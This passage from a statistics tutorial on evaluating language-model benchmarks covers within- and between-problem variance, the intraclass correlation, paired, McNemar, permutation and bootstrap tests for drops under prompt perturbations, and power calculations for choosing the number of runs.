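The factor K/(K − 1) matters most when there are few runs per problem. With 100 runs it raises the estimate by about 1%, but with two runs it doubles it. Take a problem with p = 0.5, whose true variance is 0.25. Half the time the two runs agree, so p̂ is 0 or 1 and p̂(1 − p̂) is zero. The other half they disagree, and p̂(1 − p̂) is 0.25. The average is 0.125, half the true value. In general, the average of p̂(1 − p̂) is (K − 1)/K times p(1 − p), because p̂ is calculated from the same runs and so lies closer to them than the true p does.

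Counting pairs of runs also shows where the factor comes from. Problem B passed four times and failed once, so 4 of the 10 pairs disagree. Two runs of the same prompt disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so half of 4/10 estimates p(1 − p), giving the corrected value of 0.20 in the table. The uncorrected 0.16 comes from also counting each run paired with itself, the same mistake that biases the shortcut for pass@k.

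The variance missing from the within-problem estimate is added to the between-problem estimate. Chance raises some values of p̂ and lowers others, so they are more spread out than the true success probabilities, and their variance is larger by within/K on average. An evaluator who makes neither correction will overestimate both the model's consistency and how much the problems differ in difficulty.

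Adding more problems does not correct this error. It makes the variance estimate too low on average for every problem, so it does not cancel out across a large benchmark as random errors do. With two runs per problem, the estimated within-problem variance is on average half the true value, whether the benchmark has 200 problems or two million.

Wang tested the effect on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, using 1,000 answers per problem from each of two models. With so many answers, the true variances were known almost exactly. Wang drew only five answers per problem and estimated how much the gap between the two models varied from problem to problem. Without the correction, the typical error was about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems. The error was that large because the true gap varied little, so most of the apparent variation was leftover noise between runs. The same problem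 often arises in robustness tests, because a perturbation that does nothing has no true variation in its effect.

Other formulas that are nonlinear in p have the same weakness. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* estimated pass^60, the chance of 60 passes in a row, from ten runs per task. Putting the observed pass rates into the formula gave an average error of 12.0 points. First estimating how success probabilities were distributed across tasks reduced the error to 4.9 points.

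### A baseline for the invented benchmark

So far, the model has had some chance of passing and some chance of failing each of the 200 problems in the invented benchmark. Real benchmarks contain many problems with a near-certain outcome, so the invented benchmark changes here to reflect that. The pass rate is still 70%, but the within-problem variance is now 0.10 and the between-problem variance is 0.11. For example, success probabilities of 1 on 100 problems, 0.5 on 80 and 0 on the other 20 give exactly these values.

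With one run per problem, the standard error is √(0.10/200), or 2.2 percentage points, for the fixed-benchmark question and 3.2 points for the new-problems question. With five runs per problem, the standard errors fall to 1.0 and 2.5 points.

### The intraclass correlation and the mistake of pooling

A single number can describe the split. The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, is the between-problem share of the total:

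ρ = between / (between + within).

ρ is also the correlation between two runs of the same problem. It would be 0 if every problem were equally hard, because the result of one run wouldn't help predict the next, and 1 if every problem always passed or always failed, because a second run would add no information. For the four problems in the table, ρ is 0.172/0.297, or about 0.58. For the invented benchmark, it is 0.11/0.21, or 0.52. In that benchmark, a problem chosen at random passes 70% of the time, but a problem that has passed once will pass again 86% of the time.

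Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose that evaluators of agents routinely report the intraclass correlation together with the accuracy and the within-problem variance. This would be better than reporting a score alone, but the intraclass correlation depends on the benchmark as much as on the agent. Adding 100 problems that the model always passes and 100 that it always fails to the invented benchmark would raise ρ from 0.52 to 0.79 without making the model more consistent on any problem. The within-problem variance would fall from 0.10 to 0.05. Both figures are therefore comparable between models only when the models have attempted the same problems.

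The intraclass correlation is most useful for explaining the error evaluators make when they pool their runs. Miller warned against putting pooled outcomes into the usual standard error formula, because several answers to one question are not independent draws. For example, five runs on 200 problems make 1,000 outcomes, of which about 700 are passes, and the formula gives √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000), or 1.4 points.

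| Calculation for the invented benchmark | Variance | Standard error, K = 1 | Standard error, K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-benchmark question | within/(NK) | 2.2 points | 1.0 points |
| New-problems question | (between + within/K)/N | 3.2 points | 2.5 points |
| All runs pooled | total/(NK) | 3.2 points | 1.4 points |

With five runs per problem, the pooled noise estimate is too small for generalizing to new problems, because it counts five runs of one problem as five different problems. For the fixed benchmark, it is too large because it treats differences in difficulty between problems as noise.

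The size of both errors depends on ρ. For new problems, pooling understates the variance by a factor of 1 + (K − 1)ρ, which statisticians call the design effect. Here it is 3.1, so the 1,000 runs give only as much precision as about 320 runs on separate problems. For the fixed benchmark, pooling overstates the variance by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ), or 2.1. The interval widths are wrong by the square roots of these factors.

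An evaluator who cares only about new problems does not need the split, because the standard deviation of the N values of p̂, divided by √N, already includes both parts in the right proportion. The split is necessary for the fixed-benchmark question and for deciding whether further runs are worthwhile.

### The spread of whole-benchmark scores

Many evaluators measure noise more directly by running the whole benchmark K times and taking the standard deviation of the K total scores. Bjarnason and colleagues did this with ten runs of each agent configuration and found standard deviations between 0.7 and 1.8 points. On average, this method correctly estimates how far a single run's score typically falls from the true rate on this fixed set of problems, but with only five or ten runs the estimate is imprecise.

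Suppose an evaluator runs the invented benchmark five times, and the true standard deviation of the total score is 2.2 points. The standard deviation calculated from the five totals will fall between about 0.8 and 3.7 points in 95% of such experiments. Estimating it instead from the within-problem variance in the problem-by-run table, which contains the same 1,000 outcomes, gives a value between about 2.2 and 2.3 points 95% of the time. As Wang explains, the spread of totals doesn't use the fact that the model draws its answers to each question independently. Adding up each column also discards the information in the table's 200 rows about which problems were erratic.

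The agent results have the same weakness. With the model Devstral-2 and the scaffold nano-agent, the ten scores averaged 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.8 to 2.0 points. That interval is too wide to tell whether another configuration with a standard deviation of 1.6 points is really less stable.

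The spread of totals also leaves out variation from the choice of problems, since every run uses the same ones. For Devstral-2, the standard error for new problems with one run per task is √(0.635 × 0.365/500), or 2.2 points, twice the observed spread. Wang's data page lists the same total of 2.2 points for SWE-bench Verified, averaged over many models, with 1.8 points due to the choice of problems. The squares of the two parts add up to the square of the total, so variation between runs contributes 1.3 points.

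The gap can be much wider. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 800 short Python functions. A model has to predict the output for a given input or find an input that produces a given output. With ten answers per problem, Gu and colleagues estimated the data noise at 1.5% and the model noise at 0.2%. Reporting only the model noise would understate the uncertainty about new problems more than sevenfold.

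Even the correct formula for new problems assumes that problems are drawn independently, which is often untrue of coding benchmarks. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that the 500 tasks of SWE-bench come from only 12 software projects. If a model happens to be good at one project's code, it will do better on dozens of tasks at once, and another 500 tasks from other projects could give a quite different score. Wang's figures do not correct for this and would be larger if they did. Miller gives a formula that adds a term for every pair of questions from the same group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, this formula raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The correction is not needed when the question is only about the fixed benchmark.

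The spread of totals is still useful for checking an assumption behind the estimate from the table, that a model's luck on one problem is unrelated to its luck on another in the same run. If a server fault lowered many results together in one run, the totals would vary more than the table implies. On the invented benchmark, a standard deviation of 3 points across five totals would be unremarkable, but 6 points would be a reason to search the logs.

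### What repeated runs show in practice

Zhou and colleagues applied the whole procedure to a code-writing benchmark. On 22 March 2026 they collected the 100 newest free problems from LeetCode, a website with programming exercises. They gave each problem to 16 models, five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a minimal one. Nearly all models ran at a temperature of 0.3. LeetCode's own system tested every program. They dropped one problem because a provider had returned no responses for it, which left 15,840 runs on 99 problems.

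On average over the models, 79.7% of the problems passed all five times or failed all five times under the detailed prompt. Most problems were simply within a model's reach or beyond it, and the variation between runs came from the remaining fifth. The median intraclass correlation was 0.74. (This median and the others below leave out two models that ran with inconsistent or uncontrollable settings.)

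The table shows four of the models with the detailed prompt. Its last three columns give the full width, in percentage points, of a 95% interval for the pass rate.

| Model | Pass rate | Within | Between | ρ | Fixed benchmark | New problems | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 0.064 | 0.090 | 0.59 | 4.4 | 13.3 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.1% | 0.087 | 0.163 | 0.65 | 5.2 | 17.0 | 8.7 |
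| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.3% | 0.042 | 0.209 | 0.83 | 3.6 | 18.6 | 8.8 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 0.011 | 0.218 | 0.95 | 1.9 | 18.6 | 8.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same pass rate, but Gemini's within-problem variance was twice Claude's. A noise estimate taken from another model with a similar score could therefore be badly wrong.

The pooled interval was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems (the median ratio was 2.05) and about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed benchmark (1.96). Zhou and colleagues also simulated 1,000 sets of results for each of three models, with known true pass rates. The pooled "95%" interval contained the true rate for new problems in only 60% to 72% of the simulations. The fixed-benchmark interval contained the true rate for the fixed benchmark in 91% to 95% of them, but the rate for new problems in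 only 12% to 48%. With correct intervals for new problems, the data could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking of 16.

A rough estimate of the split takes only a few runs. Zhou and colleagues estimated ρ from two runs on a random half of the problems and compared it with the value from the other half. The two values differed by about 0.10 on average. They still differed by 0.08 when both halves used all five runs, because the halves contained different problems.

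Comparing the two prompts is a small test of whether the noise measured on one wording carries over to another. The median ρ was similar for both, at 0.74 with the detailed prompt and 0.77 with the minimal one. Individual models differed more between prompts. For example, the within-problem variance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.042 to 0.021, although the confidence intervals overlap. Estimating the noise of a perturbed prompt from its own runs is safer than assuming that it matches the original's.

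Time limits may again account for some of the measured variation, since about 7% of the runs exceeded LeetCode's limit. Zhou and colleagues checked whether some of the five runs had gone systematically better than others and found no sign of it, with average pass rates between 59.5% and 60.3%. But each model's requests for a given prompt went out in a single batch, in an unknown order, so the check could not have revealed a gradual change over the hours a batch took.

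### How temperature moves the split

The small within-problem variances in these results partly reflect the low temperature of 0.3. A variant of Miller's true-or-false example shows why. Suppose the chance of a right answer at temperature 1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems. The within-problem variance is then 1/6 and the between-problem variance is 1/12, for a total of 1/4. At temperature 0, every outcome is certain, so the within-problem variance falls to 0 and the between-problem variance triples to 1/4, leaving the total unchanged.

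Wang found the same pattern in real results from CRUXEval. Prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, but the total was about the same at both. For a single model, the pass rate determines the total, so the total can't change unless the pass rate does. Wang's figures are for differences between pairs of models, where the total also depends on how often both models solve the same problems, so its stability there is an empirical finding.

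That difference also explains an apparent conflict with the LeetCode results. Wang reports that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise at temperatures between 0.7 and 1, whereas Zhou and colleagues found far more variation between problems than within them. Wang's temperatures were higher. Comparing two models on the same problems also cancels much of the difficulty they share, so variation between runs makes up more of the remaining variation.

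Lowering the temperature thus makes repeated scores agree more closely, but it does not make them better at predicting performance on new problems. It reduces noise that extra runs could have averaged away but adds noise that only extra problems can reduce. Within-problem variance measured at temperature 0.2 would also be far too small a baseline for a robustness test at 0.8, and an evaluator who used it would mistake ordinary variation between runs for an effect of the perturbation.

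## Testing whether an average drop exceeds the noise

After measuring how much outcomes vary under an unchanged prompt, an evaluator can compare a drop in the pass rate with that variation. Suppose the pass rate on the invented benchmark of 200 problems is 70% with the original prompts and 66% with the perturbed ones, and the within-problem variance is 0.10 under both.

### The paired test

The test starts from the share of runs that passed, for each problem and each prompt.

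1. For each problem, subtract the perturbed share from the original share. A problem that passed nine of ten original runs and six of ten perturbed runs gets 0.3. A problem that did better with the perturbation gets a negative number.
2. Average these differences over all N problems. The result equals the difference between the two pass rates, here four points.
3. Divide the average by its standard error to get the z-score.
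4. Convert the z-score to a p-value. A z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction gives p < 0.05.

The standard error depends on the question. Let w1 and w2 be the within-problem variances under the original and perturbed prompts, with K runs per problem for each prompt. For the fixed-benchmark question, the standard error is

√((w1 + w2) / (NK)).

For the new-problems question, it is

√((effect variance + (w1 + w2)/K) / N).

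The *effect variance* measures how much the perturbation's effect on the success probability varies across problems. It is zero if the probability falls by four points on every problem, and larger if it falls a lot on a few problems and stays the same on the rest. Miller gives a version of the second formula for comparing two models that also allows a different number of runs for each.

In the running example, the effect variance is 0.02. Suppose the original success probabilities are 1 on 100 problems, 0.5 on 80 and 0 on 20. If the perturbation lowers eight problems from 1 to 0.5 and another eight from 0.5 to 0, and does not change the other 184, the average falls four points with almost exactly these variances.

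| Runs per prompt | Question | Standard error | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed benchmark | 3.2 points | 1.3 | 0.21 |
| 1 | New problems | 3.3 points | 1.2 | 0.23 |
| 10 | Fixed benchmark | 1.0 points | 4.0 | 0.00006 |
| 10 | New problems | 1.4 points | 2.8 | 0.005 |

With one run each, the real drop in the pass rate looks like ordinary noise. With ten runs each, there is little doubt that the pass rate fell on these 200 problems. The evidence that it would also fall on other problems is good but weaker, because another set of 200 might contain fewer than 16 vulnerable problems.

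In Python, with the original outcomes in an N-by-K array A and the perturbed outcomes in B, the calculation is short:

```
d = A.mean(axis=1) - B.mean(axis=1)
drop = d.mean()
se_fixed = ((w1 + w2) / (N * K)) ** 0.5
se_new = d.std(ddof=1) / N ** 0.5
```

The last line needs no separate estimate of the effect variance, because the spread of the differences already includes it. The estimated effect variance is the variance of d minus (w1 + w2)/K. If `se_new` is smaller than `se_fixed`, this estimate is negative, and it is safer to use `se_fixed` for both questions.

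### Why the pairing matters

Someone who has only the two pass rates and their separate standard errors might combine the errors as √(SE1² + SE2²). This is valid for two unrelated sets of problems, but here both prompts use the same problems, so the formula counts the variation in their difficulty twice. With ten runs per prompt, it would give the invented benchmark a standard error of 3.6 points instead of 1.4, reducing the z-score from 2.8 to 1.1.

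Miller shows that pairing reduces the variance by 2/N times the covariance of the two sets of success probabilities, so pairing helps most when the same problems are hard both times. In his example of two models whose scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls by half, from 1/6 to 1/12. (The paper prints 1/9, an arithmetic error.) One model's scores under two wordings will usually be much more strongly correlated, and in the running example the correlation is about 0.9.

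Pairing removes the effect of shared difficulty, and averaging over runs removes noise, so the two work best together. For models that pass about half of HumanEval's 164 problems, Wang estimates that a difference between two models must reach about 12 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison of single runs. Either pairing or averaging alone lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and both together lower it to between 2 and 4.

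Wang also uses SWE-bench Verified to compare two versions of a model in training. The paired z-score was 1.7 with one prediction per task and 3.5 after averaging the predictions from five consecutive training checkpoints.

### Flips when nothing has changed

A table of flips shows where the noise comes from. If the perturbation has no effect, the expected share of problems that flip in each direction equals the within-problem variance. On the invented benchmark that variance is 0.10, so with one run per prompt, about 40 of the 200 problems should flip, about 20 from pass to fail (losses) and about 20 from fail to pass (gains).

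The real four-point fall produces 26 losses and 18 gains on average. The total of 44 flips could not be distinguished from 40 in one experiment. The signal is the excess of losses over gains, which rises from 0 to 8 of the 200 problems, or four points. By chance alone, this excess has a standard deviation of √40, or 6.3 problems, which is again 3.2 points.

Some robustness studies report how many of the problems that passed originally failed after the perturbation. On the invented benchmark, a perturbation with no real effect would still make 20 of the 140 fail, or 14%. This measure can't be negative, so chance can only raise it above zero.

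Aditi (2026), in *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations*, reports changes in both directions. Two models wrote assertions, which are formal statements of how a hardware design should behave, from code before and after rewrites that preserved its meaning. When identifiers were consistently renamed, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite failed on 19.5% of the items it had got right, but its overall accuracy rose from 53.9% to 63.7%. On 295 items, those figures imply about 31 losses and 60 gains, so the renaming helped on balance. Aditi used greedy decoding, so sampling noise may account for few of these changes. Counting only the 31 losses would still make the renaming look harmful. Aditi also warns against treating a confidence interval for the loss rate that lies above zero as a significance test.

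### A permutation test within each problem

The z-test uses a formula for the noise, whereas a permutation test estimates the noise from the data by calculating how large a drop would appear if the labels "original" and "perturbed" were arbitrary.

1. Calculate the observed drop.
2. For each problem, put its K original and K perturbed outcomes into one pool. Nine passes out of ten and six out of ten become a pool of 15 passes and 5 fails.
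3. Shuffle the pool and deal it into two groups of K, labelled "original" and "perturbed" at random. Do this separately for every problem, so that outcomes never move from one problem to another.
4. Calculate the drop again from the shuffled labels.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a drop at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

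```
pool = np.concatenate([A, B], axis=1)
count = 0
for _ in range(10_000):
    s = rng.permuted(pool, axis=1)
    fake = s[:, :K].mean() - s[:, K:].mean()
    count += abs(fake) >= abs(drop) - 1e-12
p_value = (count + 1) / 10_001
```

(Adding one to both numbers counts the observed labelling as one of the possible shuffles, so the p-value is never zero. The tiny subtraction prevents rounding errors from breaking ties.)

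This test applies to the fixed-benchmark question, because every shuffle uses the same 200 problems. In the running example with ten runs per prompt, the shuffled drops have a standard deviation of about 1.0 points, consistent with the formula.

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) uses the same idea to compare outputs by their similarity, and states the assumption it requires. If the perturbation has no effect, the pooled outputs must be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A server update between the original and perturbed runs breaks this assumption, which is another reason to interleave the runs.

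The null hypothesis is that the perturbation has no effect on any problem. If the perturbation makes 20 problems easier and another 20 harder by the same amount, the hypothesis is false, but the average drop is zero, so this test will seldom detect the effect. An evaluator who wants to detect such offsetting changes needs either a different statistic or tests of individual problems, with a correction for the number of tests.

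### A bootstrap over problems

To test whether the average drop would hold on new problems, the evaluator needs to simulate how the problems were chosen. A bootstrap does this by treating the benchmark as a stand-in for the larger population of problems and drawing new benchmarks from that stand-in.

1. Calculate the difference d between the two pass shares for every problem.
2. Draw 200 problems at random from the 200, with replacement. Some appear twice or more, and others not at all.
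3. Average their differences.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages is a 95% confidence interval for the drop.

```
means = [d[rng.integers(0, N, N)].mean() for _ in range(10_000)]
low, high = np.percentile(means, [2.5, 97.5])
```

With ten runs per prompt, the interval for the running example is about 1.2 to 6.8 points. It excludes zero, which agrees with the z-score of 2.8.

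Each problem's original and perturbed results must stay together in step 2. Drawing separate sets of problems for the original and perturbed prompts would bring back the differences in difficulty that pairing removes. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, followed this rule when testing how small edits to medical questions change a model's answers. They drew a sample of whole cases 1,000 times and calculated the results under both kinds of edit from each sample.

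Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average on a large benchmark, since the formula gives the same answer with less work. Wang shows algebraically that the two methods agree for single runs. In the running example, with 26 losses and 18 gains, the variance of the excess of losses over gains is 43.7 by the bootstrap and 44 by the sign test, which treats every flip as a fair coin toss. The bootstrap is more useful for complicated scores and grouped problems.

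If many problems come from the same software project, a perturbation may affect them similarly, so the evaluator should draw whole projects at random. Aditi drew programs because the 295 items came from only 40 programs, and one response from the model covered all the items in a program. For the z-test, Miller's correction for grouped questions also works on the differences.

### When many prompts share one wording

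Wordings can also form groups. Suppose an evaluator adds the same polite sentence to all 200 prompts and the pass rate falls. The tests above can show that this sentence lowers the pass rate, but not that politeness in general does, because the experiment includes only one polite wording.

*When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (Helm and Priebe, 2026) shows that standard tests can find a difference far too often when none exists. Helm and Priebe had language models play shoppers who answered yes or no to messages about buying shoes. They split 50 wordings of a message about sneakers into two halves and tested whether the shoppers preferred one half. Both halves meant the same, so a test at the 5% level should have found a difference about 5% of the time. Two standard tests, the sign test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, found a difference more than 80% of the time in some configurations.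 Both tests treated the shoppers as independent, although one unusual wording could push most of them in the same direction.

They treat the wording as the unit of analysis. For each wording, they average the difference over all shoppers. They then flip the signs of these averages at random and compare the real overall average with the ones the flips produce. A coding study could do the same with problems in place of shoppers, but it would need enough wordings. Five wordings allow only 32 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, no matter how many problems the benchmark has.

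### McNemar's test on single runs

Most published comparisons have only one run per problem and prompt. McNemar's test (1947) handles this case. It considers only the flips, which are problems whose outcome differs between the two prompts, and checks whether they split evenly between losses and gains. If the perturbation has no effect, each flip is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, so the number of losses is distributed like the number of heads in the same number of fair coin tosses.

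In a small example, *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) compares two methods on 20 instances. The new method solves eight that the old one got wrong and fails one that the old one got right. The other 11 are left out of the test because both methods had the same result on them. If the methods were equally good, each of the nine remaining instances would be like a fair coin toss. The chance of at least eight heads in nine tosses is 10/512, and doubling it to allow for a difference in either direction gives a p-value of 0.039.

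For larger numbers of flips there is a convenient approximation. With L losses and G gains,

z = (L − G) / √(L + G).

The 26 losses and 18 gains in the running example give z = 1.2, the same as the paired test for new problems. The results agree because the expected share of problems that flip is w1 + w2 plus the average squared change in success probability, so the flip count already includes the effect variance.

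The approximation can be misleading when there are few flips. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa et al., 2026) tested how instructions about output format, role and urgency affect five OpenAI models on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests per problem. GPT-4o-mini solved 79.3% of the 164 problems when it had to answer in JSON, and 73.2% when the prompt also gave it an expert role and stressed the importance of the task. These rates and the reported ratio of losses to gains, 2.25, imply 18 losses and 8 gains. The approximation gives p = 0.0499, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but the exact coin-toss calculation gives 0.076, the value reported in the paper. The exact calculation takes one line of code, so there is little reason to use the approximation.

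In another comparison by Jadhav and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini fell from 82.9% to 73.2% (p = 0.004). The figures imply 22 losses and 6 gains, which would normally be convincing. But they chose this pair because it had the best result with one added instruction and the worst result with three. Picking extremes from many results makes small p-values much more likely, so this one overstates the evidence unless a correction for multiple tests accounts for the selection.

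A significant result from McNemar's test supports the claim that the pass rate fell on average. Noise doesn't invalidate the test, since random flips go both ways and the calculation includes them. But only repeated runs can show how many of the flips were noise, which problems the perturbation really affected, and whether a few large effects or many small ones caused the fall.

A non-significant result is also poor evidence that a model is robust. With one run per prompt, the test would miss the true four-point drop on the invented benchmark about four times out of five.

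An evaluator with several runs per prompt also should not put them all into McNemar's test by pairing the first original run with the first perturbed run, the second with the second, and so on. This repeats the pooling mistake, because it treats ten runs on each of 200 problems as 2,000 separate problems. In the running example, ten runs would give about 260 losses and 180 gains, for a z-score of 3.8, while the correct value for new problems is 2.8.

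### Small benchmarks

The z-test assumes that the average difference follows a bell curve over repeated experiments. The central limit theorem guarantees this for large samples, but many coding benchmarks for agents have only about a hundred tasks.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated results on benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known true accuracies, and counted how often the usual intervals contained the true value. With 100 questions, the "95%" intervals for a single model's accuracy contained it 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also did poorly, and in paired comparisons of two models, all the non-Bayesian methods fell well short of 95% coverage on the smallest benchmarks.

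If none of 20 problems flips, every difference is zero, so the standard error is zero and the interval for the drop runs from 0 to 0. Yet a perturbation that flips 10% of all problems would flip none in a sample of 20 about 12% of the time.

Wang replies that with 100 questions the errors are significant only in the tails. The two positions are close. A coverage of 92.5% means the interval misses the truth 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. That matters little for a z-score of 1 or 5, but a z-score of 2.0 on 100 problems is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests. Very small p-values are also suspect because they depend entirely on the tails. Bowyer and colleagues drew their true accuracies uniformly from 0 to 1, including values near the ends, where the bell curve fits worst.

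In single-run comparisons, the amount of information about a drop depends more on the number of flips than on the number of problems. A benchmark of 500 problems with eight flips provides little information, and with five flips or fewer the exact McNemar test cannot give p < 0.05. The exact test and the permutation test do not rely on a normal approximation, so they are good choices for small benchmarks.

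Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods. These start from a *prior*, a distribution of plausible values chosen before seeing the data, and update it with the results to get a *posterior*. The posterior gives a credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the prior and the model are right. For paired results, their method draws 10,000 combinations of two accuracies and a correlation from the prior. It weights each combination by how well it predicts the observed passes and fails, then takes the middle 95% of the weighted differences in accuracy. In their simulations, the intervals contained the true value about as often as they should at every sample size. Because the method treats the questions as a random sample, it estimates the difference to expect on new problems.

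*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian method for repeated runs. The method initially treats every success probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After c passes in K runs, the estimated success probability for a problem is (c + 1)/(K + 2), so ten passes out of ten give 0.92 instead of 1. Exact formulas then give the average over the benchmark and its uncertainty σ. To compare two sets of results, the method divides the difference in averages by √(σ1² + σ2²) and converts the resulting z-score into the probability that the ranking is correct.

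On the invented benchmark with ten runs per prompt, the method shrinks the four-point drop to 3.3 points, with a z-score of about 3.2 and a 99.9% probability that the original prompts are really better. With one run per prompt, the drop shrinks to 1.3 points, the z-score is 0.6 and the probability is 71%. The paired test for the fixed benchmark gave z-scores of 4.0 and 1.3. The Bayesian z-scores are lower because, under the prior, middling success probabilities are as common as extreme ones, whereas on real benchmarks most problems nearly always pass or nearly always fail. Evaluators can replace this prior with earlier results.

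The σ in this method covers only uncertainty about the success probabilities of the problems in a fixed benchmark. A user who takes 99.9% as the probability that the perturbation lowers pass rates on such problems in general will be overconfident. Hariri and colleagues also suggest not declaring a winner while two credible intervals overlap. If both 95% intervals are equally wide, this rule requires a z-score of at least 2.8, so it misses many differences that the z-test would detect.

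### Judging a published drop without the raw data

Many papers give only the number of problems and two pass rates. That is not enough to calculate the paired standard error, but Wang found a rule that often comes close. When two models with similar accuracy p each answer every question once, the variance of the paired difference is about p(1 − p). The standard error of their difference is therefore roughly

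√(p(1 − p) / N),

which is also the ordinary standard error of one model's score. Wang checked this on many pairs of models and several benchmarks.

To see why it works, suppose both models have the same success probability on each problem, and that these probabilities follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, which is U-shaped, with most problems near 0 or 1. The within-problem variance is then exactly half of p(1 − p). The two models' runs are independent, so their variances add up to p(1 − p).

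Wang derived the rule from comparisons of different models. For one model under two prompts, if changing the prompt has no effect, the paired variance is twice the within-problem variance, or 2(1 − ρ)p(1 − p), where ρ is the intraclass correlation. The rule is therefore exact when ρ is 0.5. The invented benchmark, with ρ = 0.52, has a paired variance of 0.20, and the rule gives 0.21.

Real models are often more consistent than the rule assumes, especially at low temperatures, and the rule then overstates the standard error. In the LeetCode experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the median ρ was 0.74, which makes the rule's standard error 1.4 times too large. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it would be 1.7 times too large. A very erratic model can have a ρ near zero, which makes the rule's standard error too small by a factor of up to 1.4. A perturbation that strongly helps some problems and hurts others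 also adds effect variance that the rule leaves out. If a paper averages several runs per prompt, the rule overstates the noise because it assumes one run.

*Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* reports one small and one large change in accuracy to try the rule on. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) rewrote Python programs in ways that do not change what they do, then asked nine models to predict the output of the original and rewritten versions. One of the benchmarks was CRUXEval, which has 800 functions. GPT-5.2 predicted 86.0% of its outputs correctly for the original code, 87.0% with variables renamed, and 42.2% with `for` loops converted into `while` loops.

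For the renaming, the rule gives a standard error of √(0.86 × 0.14/800), or 1.2 points. The one-point rise has a z-score of 0.8, which is well within the noise.

The rule can be checked in this case because Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also report that 3.6% of the functions were correct only after the renaming, which is about 29 gains. A net rise of eight functions then implies about 21 losses. With 50 flips among 800 functions, the standard error is 0.9 points and the z-score is 1.1. The rule was too cautious by about 40%, as one would expect for a consistent model, but the conclusion is the same. The small rise might also reflect the study's design, which created up to two rewritten versions of each function. If a function counted as correct when the model solved either version, the model had an extra chance on the renamed code.

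The loop conversion appears to be at the other extreme. Accuracy falls from 86.0% to 42.2%, which random variation cannot explain. The rule gives a standard error of 1.2 points at the higher accuracy and 1.7 points at the lower. It isn't meant for such unequal scores, but the fall of 43.8 points is at least 25 times either standard error. Even the least favourable combination of losses and gains consistent with the two accuracies would give a z-score of 17.

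But these calculations assume that both percentages describe the same 800 functions, and a function without a `for` loop has nothing to convert. The results table gives no count of the functions that each rewrite could change. If functions without a suitable loop count as failures, the score will fall even for a model that is completely unaffected. The pattern across models points that way:

| Model | Original code | After loop conversion | Share kept | After loop unrolling | Share kept |
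|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 23.8% | 11.0% | 0.46 | 6.5% | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.2 | 26.5% | 15.0% | 0.57 | 6.6% | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 59.6% | 29.0% | 0.49 | 16.1% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.0% | 42.2% | 0.49 | 23.0% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3 | 76.8% | 29.1% | 0.38 | 24.4% | 0.32 |

Weak and strong models alike keep roughly half of their score after loop conversion. After loop unrolling, which moves the last one or two passes of a loop outside it, all nine models keep between 25% and 32%. We would expect this pattern if about half of the functions had a loop to convert, about a quarter had one to unroll, and the rewrites did little harm. Renaming, which can change nearly every function, lowered the score of only one model.

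The rewrites might really hurt all models in similar proportion, so the pattern does not prove this explanation. Telling which is true would require comparing the original and rewritten code only on functions that the rewrite changed, and using the number of those functions as N.

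## Choosing the number of runs and problems

The tests above apply to existing results. An evaluator planning an experiment needs to know how small a drop it could detect, and whether to spend extra money on more runs or more problems.

### Power and the number of runs

The *power* of an experiment is the probability that it gives a significant result when a real effect of a given size exists. On the invented benchmark, an experiment with one run per prompt has a power of just over 20% for detecting the four-point drop. Researchers usually aim for 80%.

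For the fixed-benchmark question, the required number of runs per prompt, K, depends on the true drop, δ, and the standard deviation of the whole benchmark score from one run to the next, σ.

1. The difference between the two average scores has a standard error of σ√(2/K).
2. For p < 0.05, the measured drop must exceed 1.96 standard errors.
3. The measured drop varies around δ. In 80% of experiments it is higher than δ minus 0.84 standard errors.
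4. So the power is 80% when δ − 0.84 standard errors equals 1.96 standard errors, which means that δ is 2.8 standard errors.

Solving for K gives

K = 2(z_α/2 + z_β)² σ² / δ²,

where z_α/2 is 1.96 for a 5% significance level and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power. With these values, K is about 15.7 σ²/δ². Halving the drop to be detected therefore quadruples the number of runs.

Bjarnason and colleagues used this formula to plan comparisons of coding agents. Their table covers the lowest, median and highest standard deviations from their 12 configurations:

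| Difference to detect | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
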